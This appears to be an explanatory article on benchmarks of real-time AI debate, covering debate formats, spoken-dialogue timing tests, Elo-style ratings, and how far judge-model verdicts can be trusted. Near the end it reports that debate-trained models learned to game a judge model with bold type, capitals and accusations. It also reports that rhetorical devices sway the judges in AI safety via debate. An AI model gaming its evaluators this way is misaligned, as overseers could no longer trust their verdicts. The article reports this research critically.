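# Benchmarks of real-time interactive debate as a measure of model capability

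## What counts as real-time debate, and how it is tested

Benchmarks of real-time debate put an AI language model into a live argument and measure how well it performs. Most tests of language models are static tasks, in which the model answers a fixed question, such as an exam problem, once and gets no reply. In a debate, an opponent replies, so what the model must respond to next depends on what it has just said. Researchers in three largely separate fields have studied the abilities involved. Some hold contests of argument, some run experiments on whether a chatbot can change a person's opinion, and some evaluate how voice assistants handle interruptions.

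An opponent can force a speaker to defend or narrow a claim, as in this invented exchange. Anna defends the motion, or statement under debate, that cities should make their buses free, and Ben attacks it. Anna claims that free buses take cars off the road. Ben replies that most of the new passengers would otherwise have walked or cycled, so traffic would stay the same. Anna begins to say that the air would be cleaner too, but Ben interrupts to ask for one city where car traffic fell. She cannot name one, and retreats to the narrower claim that free buses help people who struggle to pay the fare.

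A model could write Anna's opening case for free buses as a static task, without an opponent, but it could not write Ben's reply that way. His reply is a rebuttal, which answers the opponent's argument instead of restating one's own case. To make it, he had to notice that Anna's argument needs the people who switch to buses to be drivers, not pedestrians. Formal debating penalises debaters who skip rebuttal. The rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat an argument that the other side ignores as conceded, and give less weight to an answer given only in the final speech.

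When Ben interrupts, Anna has to take in his question while she is talking, judge whether it deserves an answer, and stop or carry on. After she retreats, she has to remember which claim she can no longer use. If she went on to praise the cleaner air, she would be relying on the fall in traffic that she had just failed to defend.

### Three senses of "real-time"

The phrase "real-time" covers several demands, and a test can make one of them without the others.

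In its loosest sense, real-time debate means replying to an argument that the model has not seen before. Text is enough to test this, and response time hardly matters, because a model that deliberates for two minutes over an unexpected objection still has to answer it. Written debates are normally turn-based, or half-duplex, which means that each party finishes its turn before the other begins. Wang, Lu and colleagues point out in *A Full-duplex Speech Dialogue Scheme Based On Large Language Model* that most chat models treat all dialogue this way.

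In a stricter sense, real-time debate means replying within seconds. The usual measure is latency, the delay between the end of one party's turn and the start of the other's reply, and human latency is hard to match. In *TurnBench*, Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) labelled 30 hours of recorded conversation and found that in smooth changes of speaker, the listener began a median of 151 milliseconds before the current speaker finished. Evidently people predict the end of a turn rather than waiting for it.

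Throughput is the amount of content a debater produces in a given time, which latency does not measure. In text, models have much higher throughput than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), elite competitive debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI models averaged 294 words with a latency of under a second. Speech would narrow that gap, because 294 words take nearly a minute and a half to say at the pace of the conversations in *TurnBench*, about 205 words a minute.

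In the strictest sense, real-time debate means replying while the other party is still speaking. This requires a full-duplex system, where both parties can speak and listen at the same time. Barge-in is speech that starts while the other party is talking and is meant to interrupt them. A backchannel is a short sign of listening, such as "mm-hm", that does not claim the turn. A model that confuses the two will either stop talking when the other party is only showing agreement or keep talking when they object.

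Researchers define backchannels differently. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) counts any isolated stretch of speech of 0.8 seconds or less. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) allows up to a second, but only if the other speaker is still talking half a second after it ends. Jiang and colleagues disregard length and go by whether the listener claimed the floor. They warn that an apparent gain from one benchmark to another may be an artifact of such conventions.

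A test can make one of these demands without the other. In one scenario from Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a comparison in which people hold voice calls with two hidden models and vote for one, the caller asks about a pool's Sunday opening hours. The model must answer promptly, but it faces no opposing argument. In a written debate, a model must respond to opposing arguments but doesn't have to do so quickly.

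### Debate as a contest, and its formats

Lai (2026) reports that most work on debate among language models studies multi-agent debate, which is hardly a contest: several models discuss a question to reach a better joint answer, and researchers grade that answer. Lai's paper, *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, instead examines whether later turns bring new arguments.

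The instructions given to models show how a multi-agent discussion differs from a debate contest. A multi-agent prompt in *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) tells the debaters that they need not fully agree, "as our objective is to find the correct answer". A contest prompt in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) assigns two debaters opposite statements to defend for three rounds before a judge. It forbids them to concede and tells them that "winning the game is the primary objective". A model that gives way to a better argument therefore does well in the discussion but breaks the rules of the contest. The debate format does not reliably distinguish the two, because the multi-agent prompt also assigns pro and con sides and tells each model to persuade a moderator.

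Contests take their formats from human debating. In an Oxford-style debate, two sides take turns speaking for and against a motion, and an audience decides who won. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) uses this format, with six turns per debate and five independent raters instead of an audience. British Parliamentary debate, the format of the world universities championship, has two teams of two on each side. The eight debaters each speak for seven minutes, and judges score the speakers and rank the teams. During a speech, opponents may offer a short "point of information", which the speaker may refuse.

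In cross-examination, usually one stage of a longer debate, a debater questions an opponent directly and tries to use the answers. This stage loses the most when a debate is held in text. Lai had four models debate motions from the world universities championship in eight turns, covering opening, rebuttal, cross-examination and closing. Every cross-examination turn was exactly five sentences long, so the models exchanged paragraphs instead of rapid questions and answers.

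In some benchmarks with "debate" in their names, the model does not debate. *DebateBench* (2025) consists of transcripts of 32 British Parliamentary debates, 256 speeches in all, with the officials' scores and rankings. The model reads a debate and tries to match the officials' scores and rankings. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models evaluate single speeches, using a set of more than 600. Both are static tasks that measure judging.

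### Three families of test

The three fields use quite different designs for tests in which the model has to take part. The table shows the usual design in each.

| Family | Medium | Opponent | Time limit | Interruption | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate benchmarks | Text, in alternating turns | Yes: another model or a human debater | Usually a cap on turns or words, seldom on seconds | No | Human raters or a judge model |
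| Persuasion experiments | Mostly text chat | No rival debater, only the person to be persuaded | Usually a cap on turns | No | The persuaded person, through ratings before and after |
| Spoken-dialogue evaluations | Speech | Rarely: the other party is a recording, a simulated user or a caller | Windows of milliseconds to seconds for each reply | Yes | Software for timing; a judge model or human voters for content |

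Debate benchmarks give rebuttal the most weight. The judge model in the table is a language model that reads a debate and either picks a winner or scores the debate. With enough debates, researchers can turn the verdicts into Bradley-Terry ratings, which are fitted to wins and losses between pairs of debaters.

Persuasion experiments replace the judge with a persuadee, the person whose opinion the persuader tries to change. Hackenburg and colleagues had persuadees rate their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, chat with a human or an AI persuader, and rate it again. The chats lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Some persuadees began firmly opposed, so persuaders did face resistance. But a persuadee has no incentive to find the weakest premise in an argument and may let a bad one pass, whereas an opponent like Ben is there to catch it.

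Spoken-dialogue evaluations have the pace of live argument and the strictest timing rules. In *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a voice model passes a turn-taking item if it starts to speak between 50 milliseconds before and 2.5 seconds after the user's last word. To pass a pause item, it must stay quiet through 1.5 seconds of silence in the middle of the user's sentence, then speak once the user has finished. To pass an interruption item, it must be talking when the user cuts in with an unrelated request, and its next words must address that request.

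The user in all of these items is a recording, identical for every model. He and colleagues call such a test live because the audio streams in real time, but the recording cannot respond to anything the model says. A test can therefore meet the strictest sense of "real-time" without meeting the loosest. Fukuda and colleagues describe the trade-off behind this design. If an examiner adapts to the model, each model has a different conversation, and the results become hard to compare. Fixed recordings keep the results comparable, but over several turns they stop matching what the model has actually said. This mismatch may be tolerable in small talk, but it invalidates a test of debate, because a rebuttal recorded in advance may answer an argument that the model never made.

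Whichever family a score comes from, it also raises the question of construct validity, or whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *InteractionBench* reports that GPT-Live, a commercial voice model, scored 86% on timing when its speech was timed at the point where the user would hear it, but 56% when about 1.5 seconds of network delay was removed. The delay had inflated the score, probably because the model often began to talk during the user's pauses and the delay pushed those false starts past the end of the silence, so they were scored as if the model had waited.

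The same doubt applies to arguments in text. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) found that models could write persuasive debate contributions but, when evaluating dialogues, agreed with people at a rate close to chance. The paper concludes that the models do not understand what the evaluation requires. The finding does not fully support this conclusion, because a capable debater can be a poor or idiosyncratic judge. The models tested are also old by now. Still, the finding shows that persuasive output alone is weak evidence that a model understands the argument.

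### The missing benchmark

Testing everything in the exchange about buses would require live speech, an opponent who argues back, the freedom to interrupt, and a score for the outcome. As of early December 2026, no established benchmark appears to combine all four in a debate on a motion, though several come close.

IBM's Project Debater debated trained human debaters aloud in 2019, in fixed turns. *PolyDebate* (Yin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) takes a student through a spoken one-on-one round against an AI, with a constructive speech, cross-examination, rebuttal and closing. It is also turn-based, and it grades the student's performance. To check the quality of the AI opponent, Yin and colleagues drew 100 turns from public debates, had the system reply once to each, and had another language model score the replies, so the opponent never had to defend what it had said. DebateOS's *voice debate*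 advertises live rounds with interruptions and a judge's decision, but it is a practice product for debaters and is not meant to compare models.

Work on spoken dialogue covers interruption but not competitive debate. One of the six conversation types in *TurnBench* is "argumentative". These dialogues make up about a fifth of the collection but contain 377 of the 1,151 interruptions on which annotators agreed, more than any other type. In the raw labels, before the researchers set disagreements aside, collaborative dialogues had slightly more interruptions per minute. Two people do the arguing, and the systems being tested only have to detect when a turn ends or an interruption begins.

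*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests eight conversational actions, including interrupting, holding the floor and recovering after an interruption. It checks both whether the action came on time and whether what follows makes sense. EchoChain, another recent benchmark, also examines how a reply changes after the user interrupts. The 4,691 test cases in *DuplexAct* come from casual conversation, meetings, customer service and interviews, and none come from debates.

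The closest benchmark to real-time debate is DyaFDB, by Kim and colleagues. They connect two full-duplex voice models directly, so that each hears the other with an 80-millisecond delay, then give each a private role and score both. In one task, the models play rival stands at a trade show. Each has a minute to get across three selling points, with instructions to interrupt rather than wait for a gap. Each model's score is its share of the time when only one of them is talking. In another task, the models play colleagues who must agree on a restaurant but argue for different ones, and a model scores if the pair settles on its choice.

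This test falls short of debate, although it has speech, an opponent, interruption and a winner. The models have no motion to argue over, a minute leaves little room for rebuttal, and no one grades the arguments. Only 38% of the restaurant conversations ended in a decision. In those, the model Raon-SpeechChat prevailed more than 80% of the time, and it took 69% of the speaking time against its rivals at the trade show. It may have persuaded its partners or simply outtalked them, and the score cannot distinguish between the two. All three models in the study are open models that the researchers could run on their own machines and advance in synchronized time steps, so the results do not extend to the leading commercial voice systems.

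DyaFDB also shows why a proper spoken debate benchmark would be hard to build. In a task where one model tries to extract a secret from another, the same defender revealed the secret in 39% of conversations with one attacker and 63% with another. A debate benchmark with a single fixed opponent would give every debater a precise score, but that score might well change if the opponent did.

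## Winning: how debates between models are rated

Text benchmarks can avoid depending on a single opponent by having each model debate many others, as the LLM Debate Benchmark does. In the June 2026 snapshot of this public leaderboard, which Lech Mazur maintains, 35 models had debated in 1,569 matchups, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a rating of 1767.8. The meaning of that rating depends on how Mazur calculates it from the written arguments.

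### What a win is

A debater wins when a judge decides that it argued its side better than its opponent argued the other side. The verdict is relative, so a poorly argued case wins if the opponent's is worse.

A model can win a debate without being right. In Mazur's benchmark, two models debate a motion twice, switching sides for the second debate. A strong enough model can win both debates, even though the two positions it argued can't both be right.

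Winning is also different from persuading an audience. A listener could decide that Ben beat Anna on free buses and still want free buses, perhaps for a reason that neither of them mentioned. Some Oxford-style events remove this distinction by polling the audience before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. Even where the verdict is separate, the two can be hard to tell apart, because a judge may name one side the winner for having persuaded them.

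### One motion, two debates

A debate in Mazur's benchmark takes ten written turns. The models open with their cases, then exchange rebuttals and pressure questions, and finish with closing statements. With a pressure question, a model tries to make its opponent commit itself on a weak point, as Ben did when he asked Anna for one city where car traffic fell. In a written debate, Ben could not have cut her off, but she would still have had to name a city or visibly leave the question unanswered.

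The models then swap sides and debate the same motion again, which matters because few motions are equally easy for both sides. Suppose two equally good debaters argue about free buses, and the defence wins 70% of the time, either because the evidence supports free buses or because the judge already favours them. After one debate, the defender will probably look like the better debater, but after two, each has had the easier side once and can expect one win on average.

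Swapping sides can also make a debater answer its own argument. Say Ben won the first debate. In the second he defends free buses, and Anna raises his earlier objection about passengers who used to walk or cycle. He might reply that fuller buses justify a more frequent service, which would attract drivers. If he wins again, he has shown that he can both make the objection and answer it. If Anna wins, the side attacking the motion has won twice, and the result may reflect the motion more than either debater's skill.

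Swapping sides stops a lopsided motion from favouring one debater over the other, but the motion still makes unequal debaters look closer in skill than they are, unless the researchers estimate the advantage of each side separately. For example, a debater who would beat a certain opponent 75% of the time on an even motion has odds of three to one. On the bus motion, the defence has odds of seven to three when the debaters are equally skilled. If the two advantages multiply, the stronger debater has odds of seven to one when defending (87.5%) and nine to seven when attacking (about 56%). The average is about 72%, compared with 75% on an even motion.

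### How often the judges agree

Three judge models read each debate, and each either names a clear winner or finds the debate too close. In the June snapshot, agreement between judges was 0.58 over all outcomes and 0.85 when both judges named a clear winner. The first figure is lower because it includes debates where one judge picked a winner and another found the debate too close, and such cases count as disagreements.

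An invented example shows how both figures can hold at once. Two judges read 100 debates. Both name a clear winner in 60 of them, choosing the same winner in 51 and opposite winners in only 9. Both find another 7 too close to call, and only one judge names a winner in the remaining 33. The judges therefore agree on 58% of all the debates (51 plus 7 out of 100), but on 85% of those where both name a winner (51 out of 60).

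If the real counts are similar to these, the judges disagree mostly about whether a debate was close and seldom about who won. This does less damage to a ranking, because recording a win as a draw changes a rating less than recording it as a loss. But the figure of 0.85 slightly overstates how reliable the judges are. It leaves out the debates that at least one judge found close, which are the hardest to decide, and two judges who picked winners by tossing coins would agree half the time. Judges can also agree without being accurate. Three judge models that all preferred longer speeches would agree very often, and researchers would need to compare their decisions with people's to detect the bias.

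### From verdicts to ratings

Mazur turns the verdicts into a ranking by fitting Bradley-Terry ratings. The underlying model gives each debater a strength, which is a positive number, and sets the chance that A beats B at A's share of their combined strength. A debater with a strength of 3 beats one with a strength of 1 three times out of four. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the scale familiar from chess, on which every extra 400 points multiplies the strength by ten. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings on that scale, then:

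P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Mazur's ratings appear to use the Elo scale. If so, Claude Fable 5, rated 1767.8, has a 189.6-point lead over an opponent rated 1578.2, and its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−189.6/400)), or about 75%. A 100-point lead would give a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead 91%. If the ratings use a different scale, these percentages would change, though the order of the models would stay the same.

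To fit the ratings, a computer searches for the set that makes the actual results most likely. The best fit correctly predicts each model's total number of wins, but it can be wrong about individual pairings. In an invented example, three models debate each other 20 times per pair. A beats B 15 times and B beats C 15 times, which suggests that A should beat C about 90% of the time, but A beats C only 12 times. With the average set at 1500, the best ratings are about 1586 for A, 1500 for B and 1414 for C.

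| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first model | Win rate from the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 62% |
| B against C | 75% | 62% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |

Perhaps C is unusually good at answering the arguments that A tends to use. A single rating for each model can't represent that, so the fit spreads the error over all three pairings. Ranking A over B over C is still sensible here. But if C had beaten A more often than not, the results would have formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and the fit would still have placed all three on a single scale.

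If a model has lost every debate, lowering its rating always makes that record more likely, so its best-fitting rating is minus infinity. Likewise, the best-fitting rating for a model that has won every debate is plus infinity. Whoever publishes the ranking therefore has to set some limit in both directions.

### Uneven numbers of debates

With 35 models there are 595 possible pairings, so 1,569 matchups average fewer than three per pairing. Two models can be far apart on the leaderboard after meeting rarely or not at all, because the fit also compares them through shared opponents. An advantage of this method is that nobody has to hold every possible debate many times. It works less well when some models have debated much more than others, and in the June snapshot the number of matchups per model ranged from 16 to 138.

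The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of how much this matters. It used two crowdsourced datasets of AI model performance, one of them from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same prompt. Researchers gave several rating systems part of the data and checked the resulting rankings against win rates in the rest. Bradley-Terry could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across models. Glicko, a system used in e-sports that tracks the uncertainty in each rating, was the most consistent, especially when comparisons were uneven. The data did not come from debates, but Bradley-Terry uses only who beat whom, so it probably needs evenly spread comparisons there too.

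As a rough estimate, if each debate were an independent win or loss against an equally strong opponent with a known rating, the 95% margin of error would be about 120 points either way after 16 matchups (32 debates) and about 41 points after 138 matchups. An error of 120 points can make one of two equal models look as if it would win two debates out of three. The true margins are probably wider, because the opponents' ratings are also uncertain and the two debates in a matchup share a motion. Small gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard therefore mean little, particularly when one of them has debated only a few times.

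### What a rating leaves out

Bradley-Terry ratings measure relative skill, not absolute skill. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 200 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction. Thirty-five poor debaters could produce the same leaderboard as thirty-five excellent ones if they beat each other at the same rates. For the same reason, we cannot infer from Claude Fable 5's rating of 1767.8 whether it would beat a good human debater. Finding out would require a debate between them.

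Comparing ratings over time is risky too. If a leaderboard's average rating is fixed, adding several strong models lowers the older models' ratings, even though they argue as well as before. It is better to compare the gap between two older models, which should stay about the same if the motions and judges do.

The rating also does not measure speed, because the models' turns are not timed. A model gets the same credit for a speech whether it replies at once or deliberates for several minutes. The difference in speed can be very large. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the newer Claude Fable 5.2, which led Artificial Analysis' general index of model ability in November, took more than four minutes to produce its first token (a small unit of text) and an average of 45 minutes to complete a task.

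If it paused that long before each of five turns, its opponent would wait more than 20 minutes. *InteractionBench* allows a voice model 2.5 seconds, about a hundredth of one such pause. The pauses could be shorter in a debate, because the tasks in the index are hard and a speech may need much less deliberation. But a leaderboard of untimed debates cannot show how much of its rating a model would keep under a time limit. The closest evidence in Mazur's benchmark is its ratings of some models both with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers.

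### FlagEval Debate

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, made different choices in an earlier contest, FlagEval Debate. BAAI describes the design in *Letting Large Models Debate* (2024), published on Hugging Face. It designed the contest in response to problems it saw with sites like Chatbot Arena, where two models answer a user's prompt without responding to each other. BAAI argued that many of these comparisons end in stalemate, so it takes a great many votes to separate two models, and that users often vote for style rather than content. It argued that a debate would bring out larger differences by forcing the models to engage with each other.

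BAAI used human judges, whereas Mazur uses models. Experienced debaters reviewed the debates for logic, language and depth of argument, and an audience voted. BAAI combined the two because it thought audience votes alone would introduce bias. Human judging is slower and more expensive than a panel of models, which can read thousands of debates, but it doesn't require trusting a model's verdict. The contest ran in English, Chinese, Arabic and Korean.

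BAAI also let developers tune their models for the contest by adjusting settings, strategy and style. Stepfun, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Zhipu AI each tuned their own model, and BAAI configured the other eight on its list of 13, including all those from OpenAI and Anthropic. This makes a win harder to interpret, because it could come from the model or from the effort put into its instructions, and a provider had more reason than BAAI to make that effort. But a model with no preparation may lose for reasons that have little to do with argument. In early trials, one model wrote speeches for both sides in a single turn, and others agreed with their opponents when they should have argued. BAAI refined the instructions and input format to address these errors, but each model kept making characteristic mistakes.

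The case for tuning has probably weakened since then, because these were models from 2024 and such basic errors are easier to avoid now. Benchmarks still have to choose what to hold constant. Giving every model the same instructions treats them equally but may suit some better than others, while tuning each one shows what it can do with help. A leaderboard that uses the same instructions for every model is closer to what a user would get without preparation.

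BAAI reported that a few hundred matches were enough to show clear differences, with one model well ahead in wins and another well behind. This is weaker evidence for debate than it sounds, because win counts depend on how many matches each model played, and BAAI did not publish a comparison in which the same models met in an ordinary arena for the same number of rounds. It also kept the models anonymous while providers were still tuning them, so outsiders could not check whether the leader did well elsewhere. BAAI planned to release detailed findings on reasoning and argument after receiving more of the expert reviews.

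## Judging: whether the verdicts can be trusted

Bradley-Terry ratings summarise verdicts but cannot correct them. If judges consistently preferred the worse debater, the fit would rank that debater higher, and further debates would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A leaderboard that relies on judge models therefore rests on an argument like this:

1. Judge models usually agree about who won.
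2. Judges who agree are probably right.
3. Ratings fitted to their verdicts therefore measure debating skill.

The strongest models tend to agree. In Mazur's benchmark, agreement was 0.85 when both judges named a winner. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) compared the scores that six leading models of 2025 gave to the same debate replies. On three of the four criteria, the correlation between two judges' scores was roughly 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly. Much smaller models agreed far less with the leading ones, at 0.17 to 0.27. It is harder to defend the inference that judges who agree are also accurate.

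### What agreement is worth

Suppose three judges each pick the right winner 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three will be wrong in only one debate in a thousand, so a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. If they all make the same mistakes, a unanimous verdict is right 90% of the time, the same as a single judge's.

Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judge models pairs of chatbot answers, each with a reference label for the better one, and measured how strongly the judges' errors correlated. From the average correlation, ρ, they calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the n judges on the panel:

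effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the pairs. These models made the same error on about 5% of the pairs, 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

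The panel's verdicts were still good because each judge was good, but three judges were hardly better than one. The majority verdict was right 93% of the time, compared with 92% for the average single judge. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the majority was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average judge. None of these pairs came from debates, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

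Some of these shared errors may not be errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels, across vendors and two kinds of judge model. Possible reasons it lists include shared training, disagreement among the human raters, and labeling conventions that the judges hadn't been told about.

### The Touché debates

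Miyaguchi and Johnston's team had entered the 2025 debate task at Touché, a yearly competition for systems that handle arguments. Each system debated a simulated user on 100 topics, replying five times per topic, and could draw on ten arguments retrieved from a database. The eight systems produced 4,000 replies. Official annotators marked each reply yes or no on four criteria adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation.

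In one exchange, the topic was "The Earth is not flat", and the simulated user defended it by citing photographs from space. The system, which ran on GPT-4.1, was supposed to argue against the user. It said that some people find two-dimensional images insufficient as proof, but then offered more evidence that the Earth is round, including nautical measurements and the different stars visible from the two hemispheres. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it took the user's side, while all six judge models, including GPT-4.1, passed it on all four.

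The reply is fluent and on topic, and its conclusion is true. It also looks like a rebuttal, with a doubt about the user's evidence followed by a "however", and the judges' prompt put it under the heading "counter-argument". A judge who checked only those features could miss that the reply fails because it strengthens the user's case. Ben would likewise have lost the debate if he had answered Anna by listing more benefits of free buses, no matter how well he put them.

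The competition's results show how common such failures are. The organisers included a baseline judge that evidently approved every reply, since it missed none of the good ones. For each criterion, the share of its approvals that were correct is therefore the share of all replies that met the criterion. The table compares this baseline with the six judge models, using the definitions in Touché's *Retrieval-Augmented Debating (RAD)* (2025).

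| Criterion | What it asks of a reply | Share of all replies that met it | Share that met it among those a judge model approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Does it make at least one argument, and at most one attack and one defence? | 57% | 43–59% |
| Quality | Does it draw on the retrieved arguments? | 24% | 15–18% |
| Relation | Does it fit the conversation? | 78% | 81–85% |
| Manner | Is it clear and precise? | 52% | 51–52% |

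If a judge model's approval were informative, the figures in the last column would be well above those in the column before it. The figure for Relation is only slightly higher. Approval was uninformative for Manner, and for Quality, replies that a judge model approved were less likely than average to meet the official standard.

The result for Quality is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks. About half of the replies that met the standard came from the organisers' own simple debating system, which met it every time, and the judge models scored that system below the six that ran on leading models. Miyaguchi and Johnston's abridged version of the judging prompt contains the issue, the user's argument and the reply, but none of the retrieved arguments. If the full prompt also left them out, the judges could not have checked whether a reply drew on them. In that case the set-up is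 partly at fault, but the judges still agreed closely on a question they had no way to answer.

Miyaguchi and Johnston also tested the second premise directly. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each judge's accuracy only from how the judges and some simple measures, such as length, agree with one another. These estimates hardly predicted which judges would score well officially. The rank correlation was 0.29 for Quality and 0.08 for Manner, even after the researchers allowed for similarities between related judges, and it reached only 0.58 on the best criterion, Relation. For Quality, the estimates averaged 0.687 and the judges' official scores averaged 0.244, but the gap means little because the two use different scales.

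Agreement was highest within model families. The average correlation was 0.844 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.772 between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A panel of models from one company would therefore look especially reliable because of agreement that has little to do with the debates.

### Judge models and human judges

The Touché criteria apply to single replies, and a reply can be clear and relevant yet lose the argument. Other studies compare judge models with human judges on whole speeches or debates.

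In Sternlicht and colleagues' test of speech evaluation, a judge weighs the strength of a speech's arguments, its organisation, and its style and tone. Larger models came close to individual human raters in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgement differed substantially from people's. For example, a judge might rank speeches in nearly the same order as a person does but give almost all of them four out of five. Such a judge could pick winners well enough, but its scores wouldn't help decide whether a speech was any good.

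Sternlicht and colleagues also found that speeches by GPT-4.1 received higher ratings than speeches by human experts, though they conclude only that models "may perform at a human level". The higher ratings may not mean the speeches were better, because a rater who overvalues polish would also rate a polished model above an expert. No one replied to the speeches, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 would debate a live opponent.

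People and models have often disagreed when judging the same debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), both read debates about COVID-19 claims and decided whether each claim was true. They agreed 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

*DebateBench* tests whether a model can match the officials' rankings and their scores, which are on a scale from 50 to 100. The model receives the judging manual of the world universities championship as a guide. The predicted scores of three 2024 models, o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were within five points of the official ones about 70% of the time. The official scores averaged 80.25 with a standard deviation of only 2.69, so if they follow a bell curve, giving every speech an 80 would be within five points more than 90% of the time.

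The models were little better at ranking the four teams. All three had an average error of about one. If that means one place per team, they barely improved on a random order, which would be off by 1.25 places on average.

Current models would probably do better, since hour-long debates were hard for the models of that time to process. *Debatrix* (2024) got better verdicts from ChatGPT by having it analyse a debate one speech at a time, which was enough to outperform GPT-4. But some of the disagreement might remain however capable the judge, because the officials heard the speakers' delivery, while the models only read transcripts that software had produced and another model had tidied.

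### Length, confidence and style

A judge model can also favour features unrelated to the argument. Whether a benchmark can cancel such a bias depends on whether the bias is tied to a position in the debate or to a debater.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to pick whichever side spoke last, and that the labels given to the two sides also affected its choice. Having the debaters swap sides and debate again cancels the advantage of speaking last, as long as the same side of the motion always speaks last. The effect of labels is even easier to deal with, because researchers can have the model judge the same transcript twice with the labels exchanged and record a draw if the verdict changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends this kind of repeat judgment for any comparison between two texts.

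Swapping sides does not remove the effect of style, because debaters keep the same style on both sides. If Ben writes longer and more confident speeches than Anna, and the judge likes such speeches, he has the same advantage whether he attacks free buses or defends them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judge models for 12 biases, including those towards length and assertiveness, and found severe biases in most of the models. Strong models were also biased, although the best known of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now well over a year old.

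A judge can have good reason to prefer a long or confident speech, since a longer speech may contain an extra argument and human debating rewards clear speaking. One way to test for bias is to pad a speech with sentences that add nothing and see whether the verdict changes. The weight judges give to presentation also affects the results when models debate people. In Belluzzo and colleagues' Oxford-style debates, human raters generally scored the model above its human opponents on clarity, confidence and formality, but level with them on most measures of substance. A judge who gave presentation more weight than these raters did would have put the model further ahead.

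The problem may grow if developers train models to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where a judge model's verdicts supplied the reward, the debater with the final rebuttal began using bold type, capital letters and accusations against its opponent. This observation is informal, and the same experiments gave some signs that debating improved the judge's decisions. But training would be unlikely to produce these habits if they had no effect on the verdicts.

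Judges can also share a debater's false beliefs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when judge models mark answers to factual questions, they overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. In a debate, such a judge would let a false claim pass and might penalise the opponent who challenged it.

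A panel that mixes different kinds of model reduces this risk. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the small models were often wrong. On the general set of pairs, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% of the three leading judges from different companies. On the safety pairs, the mixed panel beat every other panel. Without some trusted verdicts to compare against, people running a benchmark can't tell whether a mixed panel would make their results more or less accurate.

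The judges should also vote separately. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examines why verdicts became less robust in ChatEval, a system in which judge models debate before deciding. It suggests that a judge with a dominant tone may persuade the others to accept a bad argument, or that the first persuasive point may shape the rest of the discussion.

### What a sound standard could be

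Rhetoric sways human raters too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read a debate in which two models accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add padding, jargon or logical fallacies, or to exploit the influence of whatever a reader sees first. These devices shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side had accused the real culprit. Only 30% of the readers could afterwards identify the side that had used them.

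No single device had a statistically significant effect. The researchers also kept only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one of six judge models, so ordinary padding or jargon might have less effect. The selection also suggests that some of the same things mislead both people and judge models. If so, agreement between them is weaker evidence that a verdict is right than it seems.

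The readers chose the right suspect 63% of the time when that suspect's accuser spoke first, and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But they used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the gap could also arise if two of the stories were easier to solve.

Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' views on the motion tended to move towards the side they had named as the winner. The raters may have rewarded the side that had convinced them, or choosing a winner may have changed their minds.

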